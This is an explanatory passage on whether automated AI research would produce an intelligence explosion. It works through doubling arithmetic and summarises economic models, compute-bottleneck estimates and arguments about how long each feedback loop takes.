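AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that doubling a system's ability also doubles the speed of research, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, ignoring physical limits. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, each one takes longer than the one before, even though machines are doing more of the work.

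Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Tom Cunningham and colleagues built a series of models of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR (2026), a summary by two of them, says the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. That is close to asking whether the proportionality thesis is true. The paper's estimates are "very loose". METR (2026) can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but it lists several things that might stop one, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

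Computing power could be a serious limit, because a million automated researchers would have to share the same processors. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. One version of their model implied that it can, but the version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter implied that it can't. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* argues that progress elsewhere could help, because automating research in one field can make research in other fields more productive, and higher income can pay for more research.

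The time each generation takes may matter as much as the size of the gain. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the four-year example, the doublings would eventually have to take minutes. If training and testing a new system always took at least a month, there could be at most one doubling a month. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but real tests may take longer as systems improve. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. They expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, and any researcher, human or AI, would have to wait for those results.
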